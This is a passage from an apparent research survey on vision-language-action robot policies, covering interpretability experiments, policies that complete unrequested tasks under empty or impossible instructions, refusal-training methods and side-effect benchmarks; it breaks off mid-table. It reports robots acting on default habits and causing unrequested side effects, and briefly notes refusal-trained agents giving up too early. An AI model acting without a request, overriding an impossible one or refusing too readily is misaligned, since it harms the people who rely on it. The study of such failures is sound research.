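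Jiang and colleagues then estimated how much the instruction contributes to the actions compared with the other inputs. When an action token i attends to another token j, it receives a vector from j, scaled by the attention weight. They added up these vectors over all layers and attention heads to get e_ij, and computed j's share of the total length:

s_ij = ‖e_ij‖ / Σ_k ‖e_ik‖

The instruction's contribution is the sum of the shares of all its tokens. For π0.5, it was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot, and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks. For GR00T N1.7, it was 18.5% to 23.4% on LIBERO, 13.5% on the real robot, and about 12% on RoboTwin 2.0.

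A quarter of the total is a lot for a handful of words, since image tokens far outnumber them, although Jiang and colleagues call these contributions weak. More importantly, the share doesn't track how much the policy depends on its instruction. On LIBERO, the share varies by little more than two points, yet an unrelated sentence hurt π0.5 far more in the Goal suite than in the Long suite. On RoboTwin, where the share was tiny, an unrelated sentence still cut success from 72.8% to 48.9%.

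There are two good reasons for the mismatch. A short vector can change which of two objects the policy chooses if it points in the right direction. Also, in π0.5 the image tokens attend to the words before the action tokens attend to the image tokens, so this measure attributes to vision some of the influence that came from the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found, by cutting pathways, that this indirect influence is essential for reaching a moved object.

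Jiang and colleagues also show a case in which the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then grasped. This case may not be typical. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found that "BBQ sauce" was one of the names that drew no particular attention to their objects, while on average π0.5's attention strongly followed the moved object.

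### From grouping by object to grouping by scene

If fine-tuning preserves the object's name, it may still change something else in the network's internal state. Jiang and colleagues plotted π0.5's averaged instruction vectors with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together. Before fine-tuning on LIBERO, requests for the same object clustered together, whatever the scene. Afterwards, the points clustered by scene in the middle layers but still tended somewhat to cluster by object in the last layer.

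To measure the shift, they broke the vectors from before and after fine-tuning into the same 12 components, using a technique called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. For each component, they asked how much of its variation across the 60 combinations the scene could explain beyond what the requested object already explained, and the other way round:

U_scene = R²_both − R²_object

U_object = R²_both − R²_scene

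R² is the proportion of variation that a set of labels explains. Suppose both labels together explain 90% of a component's variation, the object alone 70% and the scene alone 15%. Then U_scene is 20% and U_object is 75%, so the component mostly distinguishes requests. After fine-tuning, all 12 components had a higher U_scene and a lower U_object at every layer examined from the second onwards.

This is compatible with near-perfect probe accuracy, because a probe can pick out a small but consistent difference. It also fits *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which compared π0.5's internal representations across training stages and found that those of text changed much more than those of images. The grouping by object was clear before fine-tuning, so the dominance of the scene reflects narrow fine-tuning rather than VLA policies in general.

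The scene accounts for more of the variation, but that is not enough to conclude that it now controls the arm. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered instructions from LIBERO's Long suite and measured how much this changed the internal state of GR00T N1.7's action module and its predicted actions. Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects on the actions but left the overall geometry of the internal state comparatively unchanged. They scored the predictions against the original demonstrations, so their results show that the words affect the predicted actions, not that the policy interprets them correctly.

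Grant and colleagues also found that a small internal change can have a large effect. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activity as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. They averaged π0.5's activity over its 50 action tokens, reconstructed it with an autoencoder, and put the reconstruction back into the policy. The reconstruction preserved more than 95% of the variation by their measure, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% because the small remainder contained what mattered for behaviour.

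Jiang and colleagues say that their analyses of attention and representations describe how a policy preserves the request while taking the wrong action, but do not establish what causes this.

### Changing the internal state

Causal evidence requires an intervention. Shi and colleagues blocked attention between parts of the network and measured success on the standard LIBERO tasks, with 200 episodes per suite. For π0.5, they blocked the exchange between image and word tokens, the action tokens' access to the words, or their access to the images:

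| Blocked in π0.5 | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Exchange between images and words | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Actions' access to words | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| Both of the above | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |
| Actions' access to images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The Goal column is the most informative about language because only the instruction identifies the task there. The policy did as well as usual when its action tokens couldn't attend to the words, provided the images and words had already exchanged information. Without that exchange, it succeeded about as often as a policy that always does the same one of the ten tasks, even though its action tokens could still attend to the words. So on Goal, π0.5 acts on information about the request that has already been combined with the scene. A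 probe that recovers an object's name from the word tokens is weak evidence of what the policy acts on.

The Long column shows a limit of the method. Blocking the exchange reduced success to zero, but also blocking the actions' access to words brought it back to 71.5%. The policy did better with less information, so words that had never mixed with the images must have disrupted it. A fall in success after blocking a route can therefore reflect the abnormal internal state that the block creates, and not just the loss of the information the route normally carries. For this reason, Shi and colleagues treat their results as showing what is necessary under this particular intervention.

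OpenVLA's success, by contrast, fell to zero in every suite when its actions lost access to the text. Its text tokens come after the image tokens and can collect information from them, so blocking access to the text may have removed much of the information about the scene along with the instruction.

Activation patching, which is more specific than cutting, copies part of the internal state from one run into another to test what that part carries. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports that Swann and colleagues applied it to π0.5 and found that image tokens can carry the requested object's location. When they copied those tokens from a run with a different instruction, the arm could switch to the object named in that instruction. They also found location information in later text tokens.

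The state encodes where the requested object is, and changing the state changes where the arm goes. This is closer to what we would want from a represented goal than anything a probe on the instruction tokens can provide.

Grant and colleagues did something similar over whole episodes, recording a policy's activity during a successful run with the correct instruction and putting it into a run with no instruction. Replacing the activity of π0.5's vision-language model raised its success from 6% to 80% on Goal and from 22% to 70% on Object, with 50 episodes per suite. Much of this recovery may come from the instruction's words, since the recorded run had an instruction and the vision-language model processes words as well as images. Grant and colleagues instead present the result as evidence that visual context dominates, but a narrower edit supports the role of the words. Changing only the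 activity at the instruction's positions restored the choice of task in runs with no instruction for four of the five VLA policies they tested, while random edits and edits taken from the wrong task did not. The exception, OpenVLA-OFT, has no separate vision-language pathway.

### How much does replaying a movement show?

Grant and colleagues' best-known result concerns the action expert. They recorded its activity while π0.5 did task A in one scene, then inserted that activity while the policy was looking at a different scene with an instruction for task B. To score the outcome, they compared the direction of each resulting action with the actions of both original runs:

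Δ = cos(a_injected, a_A) − cos(a_injected, a_B)

A positive Δ means that the action was more like task A than task B. Excluding near-ties, where Δ was within 0.05 of zero, Δ was positive 99.6% of the time over 1,968 episodes. The robot completed task B in only 2.6% of episodes. For GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA, Δ was positive only 57.0% and 52.1% of the time, respectively.

The π0.5 experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that fine-tuned policies learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed places in the workspace. At every step, they replaced the activity of all 50 action tokens with recorded activity in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers (layers 16 and 17, counting from zero). By that point the network has almost finished computing the motor commands, so inserting the recorded activity is close to playing back recorded commands. We would expect a playback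 to ignore the new scene whether or not the policy normally does.

Their test on a real UR10e arm supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks and inserted the activity for stacking blocks while the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. The robot stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. When they swapped the two tasks, it followed the inserted task in 18 of 26 trials. Random activity of the same strength almost never had this effect. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recorded run. The arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials with the inserted activity, and to the new position without it. So the late activity was tied to coordinates, but the policy could normally adjust that activity to what the camera showed, at least over short distances.

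Internal features can also control how a robot moves without changing its task. Grant and colleagues report that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) changed the speed of movement and how high the arm lifted in OpenVLA and π0-FAST by fixing the activity of selected neurons. Such a neuron affects the robot's speed, but it would be odd to conclude from this that speed is the robot's goal. Grant and colleagues also report that Swann and colleagues steered π0.5's choice of object on a real robot with an empty prompt, by adjusting features from a sparse autoencoder. This result is more relevant here because it shows that an internal state can select an object without an instruction.

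### When would a represented request be a goal?

Suppose a probe shows that a policy represents a request for milk while its arm picks up the ketchup. On the strongest reading of "goal" used earlier, the request is the policy's target only if it reliably guides the arm to the milk, wherever the milk is. The probe shows that a separately trained classifier can recover the object's name from the policy's activations. It doesn't show whether the action tokens depend on that name or, if they do, whether the name guides the arm to the milk or to a place where milk once stood.

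Jiang and colleagues describe the failures as a "representation-to-control grounding gap", a phrase that covers at least two faults. The network may retain the word "milk" without ever connecting it to the carton in view, in which case better grounding is the obvious remedy. Or it may locate the carton but still send the arm elsewhere because another influence is stronger. This second case is harder to reconcile with the thesis that every misaligned act is a failure of grounding. Near-perfect probe accuracy on the instruction tokens is equally compatible with both cases. The patching and blocking experiments suggest that π0.5 can link an object's name to its location and then to a movement, so the second description is probably right for some objects.

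We should be just as cautious about a probe that decodes the scene. A policy that works by sight has to represent its surroundings to find the basket, so we would expect a probe to tell the ten scenes apart. Task scrubbing, the method of Gerigk and colleagues, also left a scene's usual task decodable in policies that no longer acted on it.

The evidence for a scene-bound disposition is behavioral, since the arm went for the usual object in most of Jiang and colleagues' trials. To trace that disposition to an internal representation of the scene, an experimenter would have to change only that representation and keep the camera images and instruction the same. Chen and colleagues redirected the arm by replacing π0.5's stored state, but this changed the representations of both the scene and the instruction. The case for calling the disposition a rival goal would be much stronger if changing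 only the scene's representation sent the arm to another scene's usual target, and the arm still found that target after someone had moved it.

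## What does the policy do when it has no task, or an impossible one?

An arm that picks up the wrong object may have failed to connect the words with the scene. That failure can't explain what the arm does when the instruction is empty. If a policy's goals came entirely from its instruction, an empty instruction would give it nothing to pursue, and we would expect the arm to stay roughly where it is.

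*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the arm stays still. Fang and colleagues, and Xie and Alanwar, had already seen policies without a readable instruction grasp the usual object or fall back on a default task, but neither group measured this. The new tests used six checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) in the scene shared by the ten tasks of LIBERO's Goal suite.

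Jang and colleagues ran each checkpoint from the same 200 starting states with the same random seeds under every instruction, so only the words differed. After every step, they checked the success conditions of all ten tasks. They counted a run as a non-start if the robot completed no task, touched nothing and kept its gripper within 5 cm of where it began. The 5 cm limit is lenient, since an arm commanded to hold still moves a few millimetres at most.

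### Always a movement, often a whole task

None of the six checkpoints produced a single non-start, whether the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". Five of them often went on to complete one of the scene's tasks. (Evo-1, which is new here, is a policy built on a vision-language model with a billion parameters.)

| Checkpoint | Right task, normal instruction | Any task, empty instruction | Any task, "do something" | Any task, "xxx" | Most common tasks when empty (runs out of 200) |
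|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% | Bowl on plate (119), bowl on stove (28) |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% | Wine bottle on rack (52), stove on (45) |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% | Bowl on plate (70), bowl on cabinet (14) |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's own | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% | Bowl on cabinet (45), stove on (15) |
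| FastWAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% | Bowl on plate (53) |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | Stove on (5) |

Without an instruction, π0.5 nearly always finished some task, but the usual success score would miss most of this behavior. Each starting state belongs to one of the ten tasks, and the score counts only that task, which π0.5 completed in only 9.0% of runs.

SmolVLA completed almost no tasks, but it still moved. With an empty instruction, its gripper touched the stove before anything else in 198 of 200 runs. With "do something", it touched nothing in 153 runs, and in those runs the arm typically strayed 42 cm from its starting point. SmolVLA was also the least successful checkpoint with normal instructions, so we can't tell whether it has no default task or has one that it performs badly.

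Since all six checkpoints faced the same scenes, Jang and colleagues conclude that the default task depends on the checkpoint and its training. More specifically, a policy without an instruction may fall back on whatever it was trained to do most often. In their counts, π0.5, FastWAM and Evo-1 all favoured putting the bowl on the plate, and as far as the documentation shows, all three learned from the four LIBERO suites together. Of the 40 tasks in those suites, 11 end with a bowl on a plate: all ten in the Spatial suite and one in Goal. Both GR00T checkpoints, whose last training stage used Goal alone, favoured other tasks. One could test this explanation by changing the mix of demonstrations and seeing whether the default task changes too.

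The default is only a tendency. Jang and colleagues gave the GR00T checkpoints an empty instruction and varied only the random noise used to generate actions. The same starting state led to the same outcome in just 47 to 65% of cases. When told to "do something", Evo-1 put the bowl on the stove about as often as on the plate.

### The words choose the task but not whether to begin

Two further tests, run only on the GR00T checkpoints, separate which task the robot does from whether it starts one. In the first, the robot received the instruction for another of the ten tasks. The fine-tuned checkpoint completed the requested task in 92.0% of runs and NVIDIA's own in 96.0%, about as often as with the original instructions. From the same starting states without an instruction, the two checkpoints completed that task in 3.0% and 5.0% of runs, so the instruction determined which task the robot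 did.

In the second test, the instructions named objects in the scene but asked for something the robot can't do, such as "eat the cream cheese", "paint the cabinet red" or "throw the bowl at the wall". Neither checkpoint held still in any run. The fine-tuned checkpoint completed some feasible task in 61.0% of runs, and NVIDIA's did so in 73.0%. When the instructions asked for things that weren't there, such as a banana or a refrigerator, the fine-tuned checkpoint completed a task in 63.5% of runs.

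For the fine-tuned checkpoint, these rates are almost the same as with no instruction. NVIDIA's checkpoint completed more tasks with an impossible instruction than with none (73.0% against 43.5%). One possible reason is that a sentence containing "bowl" or "plate" resembles a training instruction and triggers the movement that went with it, but Jang and colleagues do not establish how the checkpoints select a task in these cases.

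These results count against the thesis that all goal content comes from the instruction. The instruction seems to select among tasks, while the tendency to begin one comes from the weights. That tendency is a disposition in the sense used here, and it appears even where the policy grounds ordinary instructions well. However, the evidence for the full pattern is limited to two checkpoints with the same architecture in one simulated kitchen.

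An engineer can keep a robot from acting on an empty string by blocking its motors until a command arrives, so a defender of the thesis might dismiss that case as an abnormal input. Jang and colleagues calculated from their recorded runs that such a lock would have prevented the 188 tasks that π0.5 completed without an instruction, but not the 180 it completed after "do something" or the 173 after "xxx". A robot that takes spoken commands may well receive inputs like these, for example when its microphone picks up a nearby conversation. The lock also wouldn't stop a robot from acting on a well-formed but impossible request.

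### Training data with no examples of waiting

Jang and colleagues attribute the tendency to a lack of demonstrations in which the right response is to wait. Some developers also delete the steps in which the arm doesn't move, and both GR00T checkpoints were trained on a version of the Goal data without them.

This explanation is plausible, but no experiment compared training with and without the motionless steps. Keeping those steps would probably not be enough to teach a policy to wait for a task, because a pause in the middle of a demonstration is paired with a valid instruction. It could only teach the policy to pause during a task.

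### Three attempts to make the arm wait

Jang and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, which was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of each instruction. This produced no non-starts in any of the six checkpoints, and Evo-1, FastWAM and NVIDIA's GR00T completed more unrequested tasks than before. When the prefix preceded a normal instruction, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies evidently used the added words to select a movement rather than to decide whether to move. Jang and colleagues tried only one wording, but no training example had ever linked such a sentence to stillness, so another wording seems unlikely to do much better.

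The second remedy is a gate outside the policy, based on the idea that a real instruction should change what the policy plans to do. At the start of a run, the policy plans one chunk of actions with the instruction l and another with an empty instruction ∅, from the same image and the same noise. The gate computes

d = average over the chunk of ‖(a_t(l) − a_t(∅)) / σ‖

where a_t is the action planned for step t, and dividing by σ puts the different components of an action on a common scale. If d is greater than a threshold τ, the policy acts for the rest of the run. Otherwise the arm holds still. To set τ, Jang and colleagues gave each checkpoint the same instruction repeatedly with different noise and chose a value that exceeded 95% of the resulting differences.

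For the fine-tuned GR00T, τ was 1.18. The median d was 0.18 for "xxx", 0.23 for "do something" and 2.67 for real instructions, so the gate separated them easily. It worked for five of the six checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Success with no remedy | Success with prefix | Success with gate | Non-starts with gate when no task was specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 73.5% | 66.0–100% |
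| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 98.5–100% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's own | 96.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 99.0–100% |
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 82.0% | 95.5% | 96.0–100% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 1.0% | 67.5% | 100% |

With π0.5, the gate let through 34.0% of the "xxx" runs and blocked 22.0% of the runs with a real instruction. The wrongly blocked runs came mostly from three tasks, including π0.5's own default task. This weakness seems to be part of the method, because when someone asks for what the policy would have done anyway, the two planned chunks are nearly the same and the gate holds the arm. With impossible requests, the gate would probably make the opposite mistake and let them through, because a request like "throw the bowl at the wall" may well change the first movement. Jang and colleagues didn't run the gate on such requests.

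The gate also works only at the start of a run. On the first image, the fine-tuned GR00T produced action chunks within τ of each other for 11.1% of pairs of different instructions. By step 75, when the gripper had usually touched an object, that share was 94.6%. A gate that kept checking would stop robots halfway through tasks that people had asked for.

The third remedy supplies the missing examples. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on 200 demonstrations, using three random seeds to produce three checkpoints. In about 15% of the training samples, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and the demonstrated action with no movement. In 1,800 runs with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", the checkpoints completed no tasks and hardly ever touched anything. Their success rates with normal instructions stayed between 91.5% and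 95.0%.

Keeping the arm in place was harder. One checkpoint held still in 87.5 to 100% of runs, depending on the input, but the other two did so in only 25.0 to 81.0% and 1.0 to 57.0%. The arm usually drifted, and less than 0.2 mm of drift per step is enough to exceed the 5 cm limit in a 300-step run.

None of the three checkpoints held still in any run when the instruction asked for an absent object. They completed some other task in 66 to 70% of those runs, compared with 63.5% for the checkpoint without the special training. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task, but this didn't make them check whether a task is possible. This failure matters more in practice, because people are more likely to ask a robot for something that isn't there than to give it a meaningless instruction such as "xxx".

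### Requests that rest on a mistake

Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) studied such requests on a larger scale in *ConflictVLA-Bench*. They wrote 1,413 impossible instructions for LIBERO scenes. Each one contradicts itself, names an object that isn't in the scene, assumes a spatial relation that doesn't hold, or requires something physically infeasible. They matched every run on an impossible instruction with a run of the same policy, from the same starting state, on the valid original. They tested eight policies, including VLA-JEPA and UniVLA, which they group with the world models.

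A policy can fail at the original task because it stopped pursuing it or because it kept trying and fumbled. To distinguish these, Hou and colleagues took the cases in which a policy completed the valid task but not its flawed version. They measured how much closer the gripper got to the original object in the flawed run, as a percentage of how much closer it got in the valid run. They also measured the percentage by which the commanded movements shrank between the valid run and the flawed one. An arm that never moved in the flawed run would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

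| Policy | Completed valid task | Completed original task despite the flaw | Approach to original object, failed runs | Reduction in movement, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 68.7% | 37.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 68.8% | 13.3% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 74.1% | 17.8% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 58.6% | 19.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% | 19.9% |
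| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 67.4% | 32.0% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 70.2% | 20.1% |

So a drop in success doesn't show that a policy has declined the request. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 56.2 percentage points, the most of any policy, but in its failed runs the arm kept moving and got much of the way to the original object. Hou and colleagues call this "Failed Persistence", and note that the failed runs vary too much for the label to fit all of them. In some, the policy may also have completed another task in the scene, which the benchmark would miss because it checks only the original goal.

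Their third piece of evidence is weaker. They compare the gripper's path over the first 20 actions with its path in the valid run, using the score exp(−D / 10 cm), where D is the average distance between the two paths after alignment. The averages for failed runs lie between 0.65 and 0.85, but even a motionless arm could score almost as high. If the arm normally moves 10 cm in a straight line during those 20 actions, an arm that never left its starting point would be 5 cm away on average and would score about 0.6. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether a policy is still pursuing its old task.

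How often the robot still completed the original task depended on the kind of flaw in the instruction. Averaged over the eight policies, it did so in 69.9% of runs when the instruction contradicted itself, 64.3% when it named an absent object and about 47% when it required something physically impossible. π0.5 completed the original task in 93.8% of runs with a self-contradictory instruction, compared with 95.0% with the valid one. We would expect this from a policy that uses the instruction to look up a familiar movement, since a flawed instruction can still resemble the original.

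Carrying on is sometimes the right response to a mistaken request. Someone who asks for "the bowl to the left of the plate" when the only bowl is on the right would probably be happy to get that bowl. But a robot would also have to stop when the mistake matters, and the policies showed little sign of making that distinction. Prompting them to check the request's premises and not act if they found a conflict didn't help consistently. With π0-FAST, the prompt cut completions of flawed tasks by 20.8 points, but it cut completions of valid tasks by 38.8.

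### Is the missing object a grounding problem?

These results all come from LIBERO, but a real robot shows the same tendency. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025), a UR10e arm faced a table with a single object, such as ketchup, and an instruction to put a different object, such as mustard, in the bin. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 picked up the wrong object, often in more than 75% of trials. In a longer test with 100 trials per policy, π0.5 left the object alone in at most about 40% of trials, and π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5 did so in 10 to 15%.

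Vo and colleagues blame fine-tuning data without negative cases. Each of their 2,000 demonstrations showed one object next to a bin, and the instruction always named that object. A policy could fit these data perfectly by picking up whatever was on the table. The instruction was as redundant as it is in LIBERO's Object suite, and broad pretraining evidently didn't prevent the policy from learning this habit.

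Their remedy is to filter the policy's input. A separate vision-language model finds the parts of the camera image that match the objects in the instruction. The system then blanks out everything else and passes on only a depth map of what remains. If someone asks for mustard and there is only ketchup, the ketchup disappears from the policy's input. With this module, π0 and π0-FAST left the wrong object alone in about 95% of trials, although they were trained on the same demonstrations and on no examples of refusal.

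Better grounding alone prevented nearly all the wrong grasps, which is good evidence for the thesis that misaligned acts are failures of grounding. However, Vo and colleagues counted a trial as a success whenever the robot picked nothing up, even if the arm moved. The module may have removed the object the policy would have grasped without changing the policy's tendency to act. Measuring how far the gripper travels, as Jang and colleagues did, would show whether this happened.

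### Policies that can say no

Other researchers give the policy an explicit way to refuse. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a policy called Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA) to respond in words as well as actions. It is meant to point out when a request has a false premise and suggest an alternative. The training data come from nine simulated tasks and pair valid requests with flawed ones. According to the project page, *IVA*, the policy detected 100% of requests for plausible but absent objects and 97.78% of absurd requests. It succeeded at 42.67% of valid tasks, compared with 38.67% for the baseline, a difference well within the margin of error. Learning to refuse therefore did not measurably reduce success on valid tasks, though the baseline already failed most of them.

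In *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the network itself decides whether to act on an instruction. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and generates one of two special tokens. One carries a summary of the task to a separate movement policy, and the other becomes a vector of zeros that stops the arm. The training set contains more than 14,000 flawed instructions of six kinds, including instructions that refer to missing objects, require movements the arm can't make, are unsafe or make no sense.

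Song and colleagues tested the system in simulation by giving it one flawed instruction followed by five feasible ones in unfamiliar wording. The score is the number of feasible tasks the robot completed in a row, and excludes the flawed instruction. The researchers trained two baselines, 3D Diffuser Actor (a movement policy without a large language model) and RoboFlamingo (an older VLA policy), to stay still after flawed instructions. A third baseline used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to screen instructions for 3D Diffuser Actor.

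| System | Tasks completed, no flawed instruction | Tasks completed after a flawed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| RoboFlamingo | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o and 3D Diffuser Actor | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | 2.48 | 2.26 |

RationalVLA scored highest by a wide margin, but it already had most of that lead before it received a flawed instruction. It was better at interpreting unfamiliar wording. The flawed instruction lowered its score by about 9%, and the score of the system with GPT-4o by about 8%. These comparisons are rough because some systems were trained differently for the two columns. Still, the score is at best indirect evidence that RationalVLA is better at refusing.

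One of their examples shows why refusal matters even when nothing gets damaged. When asked for an orange block that wasn't there, RoboFlamingo picked up the red one and put it in a cabinet. That made the next instruction, to lift the red block from the table, impossible.

Both of these systems might be reacting to the wording alone, as the fine-tuned GR00T checkpoints did. "Open the top elephant", one of the absurd requests for IVA, is recognisably wrong from the text. Song and colleagues made many of their flawed instructions by swapping a word, so that "push the blue block" became "push the orange block". If no training scene has an orange block, a system could correctly refuse based on the word "orange" alone. Jang and colleagues propose a useful control, a filter that reads only the text. A more demanding test would use the same sentence in two scenes, one with the object and one without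 it.

A policy that has learned to refuse may also refuse too readily. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent searches a building for a target that may not exist, simply adding a "not found" action could lead the agent to give up too early. A robot can see at a glance that an object is missing from a small table, but it has to search a house before it can know the object isn't there.

### A goal, a habit or a gap in the data?

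"A gap in the data" and "a habit" are compatible explanations, because the gap is in the training set and the habit is in the weights. The gap explains why training never discouraged the policy from starting a task, but not why π0.5 without an instruction put the bowl on the plate 119 times instead of moving its arm aimlessly. For that to happen, the weights must already make some complete behaviours more likely than others.

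The behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization only if the policy is capable of the intended goal, which here is to wait. GR00T N1.7 was capable of leaving things alone by Shah and colleagues' fine-tuning test, since modest fine-tuning stopped it from completing tasks without an instruction. It is less clear whether it could keep still, because only one of the three fine-tuned checkpoints kept still reliably.

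Showing that a policy has a goal, whether that is *acting* itself or the outcome of its default task, would take more evidence. If π0.5 without an instruction has the goal, in any useful sense, of getting the bowl onto the plate, it should leave the bowl alone when it is already there and look for the plate when someone has moved it. If it is only following a habit, the arm should go through the usual motions regardless. Evidence from instructed policies favours habit. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing that a robot was supposed to fetch, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot where the bottle usually stood. A policy with the more general goal of being active should switch to another task when its default is blocked, but none of these experiments tested for that.

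An experiment could also test how much the gap matters. Suppose a policy learns from scenes in which the same request is sometimes feasible and sometimes not, and the demonstrations show the robot staying still when it isn't. If missing examples were the whole problem, the policy should also wait when someone asks for a new object that isn't there. If it waits only when the missing object is one from its training scenes, the examples have merely added exceptions to a habit of starting to move.

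## Does the policy respect what the instruction leaves unsaid?

Even when a robot does the task, the instruction determines only part of what it does. "Bring the cup" specifies an outcome but leaves open how hard to grip, how fast to move, which way to go around the vase, and whether to wait because a child is reaching for the same cup. People leave these details out because they expect the listener to fill them in. A VLA policy has to fill them in because every motor command has some force and direction, and it can draw only on its demonstrations and whatever its backbone has kept from web data.

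Two policies could follow the same instruction equally well but differ in what they break along the way. If this difference is consistent, it must come from their weights, because the instruction is the same.

### Side effects, compared with what?

A side effect is a change to the world that the instruction neither asked for nor required. To count side effects, we need a baseline, meaning a state of the world to compare the result with. The simplest is the initial state. For each object i that the task doesn't involve, one measures how far it has moved between the start and the end of the run, at time T:

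d_i = ‖x_i(T) − x_i(0)‖

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene that shows the limits of this measure. A coffee can supports a white bottle, and the instruction is to move the can onto a plate. Suppose that in one run the robot takes the can straight away, and the bottle falls and comes to rest 20 cm from where it stood. In another run, the robot first sets the bottle down 20 cm to the side and then moves the can. Both runs succeed, and d is 20 cm for the bottle in each, so d does not distinguish a fall from a move that was necessary for doing the task safely.

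Luo and colleagues therefore score the order of events. A run counts as unsafe if the robot starts to move the can, at time t_commit, before it has made the bottle safe, at time t_resolve:

violation if t_commit < t_resolve

Another option is an inaction baseline, which compares the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This matters when something is already moving. If an apple was already rolling off the table, its fall counts against the robot under the initial-state baseline but not under the inaction baseline. A collision rule in *Prism-GRPO* (2026) comes close to this. In a pot-lifting task, it counts any other object that visibly moves *because of the robot*, however gentle the touch.

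### What a success score hides

Standard LIBERO scores depend only on the final goal test, so they contain no information about side effects. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, kept the tasks as they were and recorded what else happened. They set eight kinds of limit, including 200 newtons of contact force, 5 mm of movement for a bystander object and 15° of tilt for an object the robot is carrying. They dropped a limit where the task requires breaking it, such as tilting a bottle to put it in a wine rack. Each policy had 800 runs:

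| Policy | Completed the task | Stayed within all limits | Completed the task but broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.8% | 80.1% | 18.1% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% |
| π0 | 93.9% | 77.5% | 19.2% |
| SmolVLA | 73.2% | 72.9% | 11.9% |

So more than a fifth of π0.5's successes broke at least one limit. In the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa-365, the share ranged from 38% to 56% across the nine policies tested. Fan and colleagues ran five of those policies from the same starting states. The five policies' success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but between 45.5% and 47.5% of each policy's successes were unsafe, so the policies that succeeded more often did not have a much smaller share of unsafe successes.

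The figures depend on where the limits are set, and not every violation is strictly a side effect. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit. If the task can't be done any other way, it requires that contact and the limit is too strict. Simulated contact forces are also imprecise, and most force violations in LIBERO lasted a single control step. Displaced objects are stronger evidence because they usually stayed displaced. A small pilot on a real arm found 4 unsafe runs among 26 successes.

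Some of this damage is clumsiness. Across the benchmark, 58% of failed runs broke a limit, compared with 22% of successful ones. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, built 66 simulated scenarios with hazards such as hot surfaces and nearby fragile objects, and found that the more capable policies were also safer. Of OpenVLA-OFT's successes, 12.5% were unsafe, compared with 37.5% for ACT, a simpler imitation-learning policy. They conclude that safety in such scenes depends largely on perception and control. The camera-fault tests in *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) support this. With objects removed from the wrist camera's image, π0.5 displaced something other than its target in 20.0% of 150 episodes when it had joint readings, and in 32.7% when it didn't. The increase came from having less information, not from a change in the policy's values.

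So a count of displaced objects mixes capability errors with disregard. To isolate disregard, we need cases where the policy could have done the same task carefully.

### Asking for care and training for it

If a policy is careless only because nobody mentioned care, mentioning it should help. Luo and colleagues tried this on 97 tasks, each of which has at least one safe and one unsafe way to reach the goal. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two policies that also predict future states, DreamZero and Cosmos3 Nano Policy. None of the four had any fine-tuning on these tasks, so the results reach beyond the narrow LIBERO setting, although they still come from simulation. The averages were:

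| Instruction | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe share of completions |
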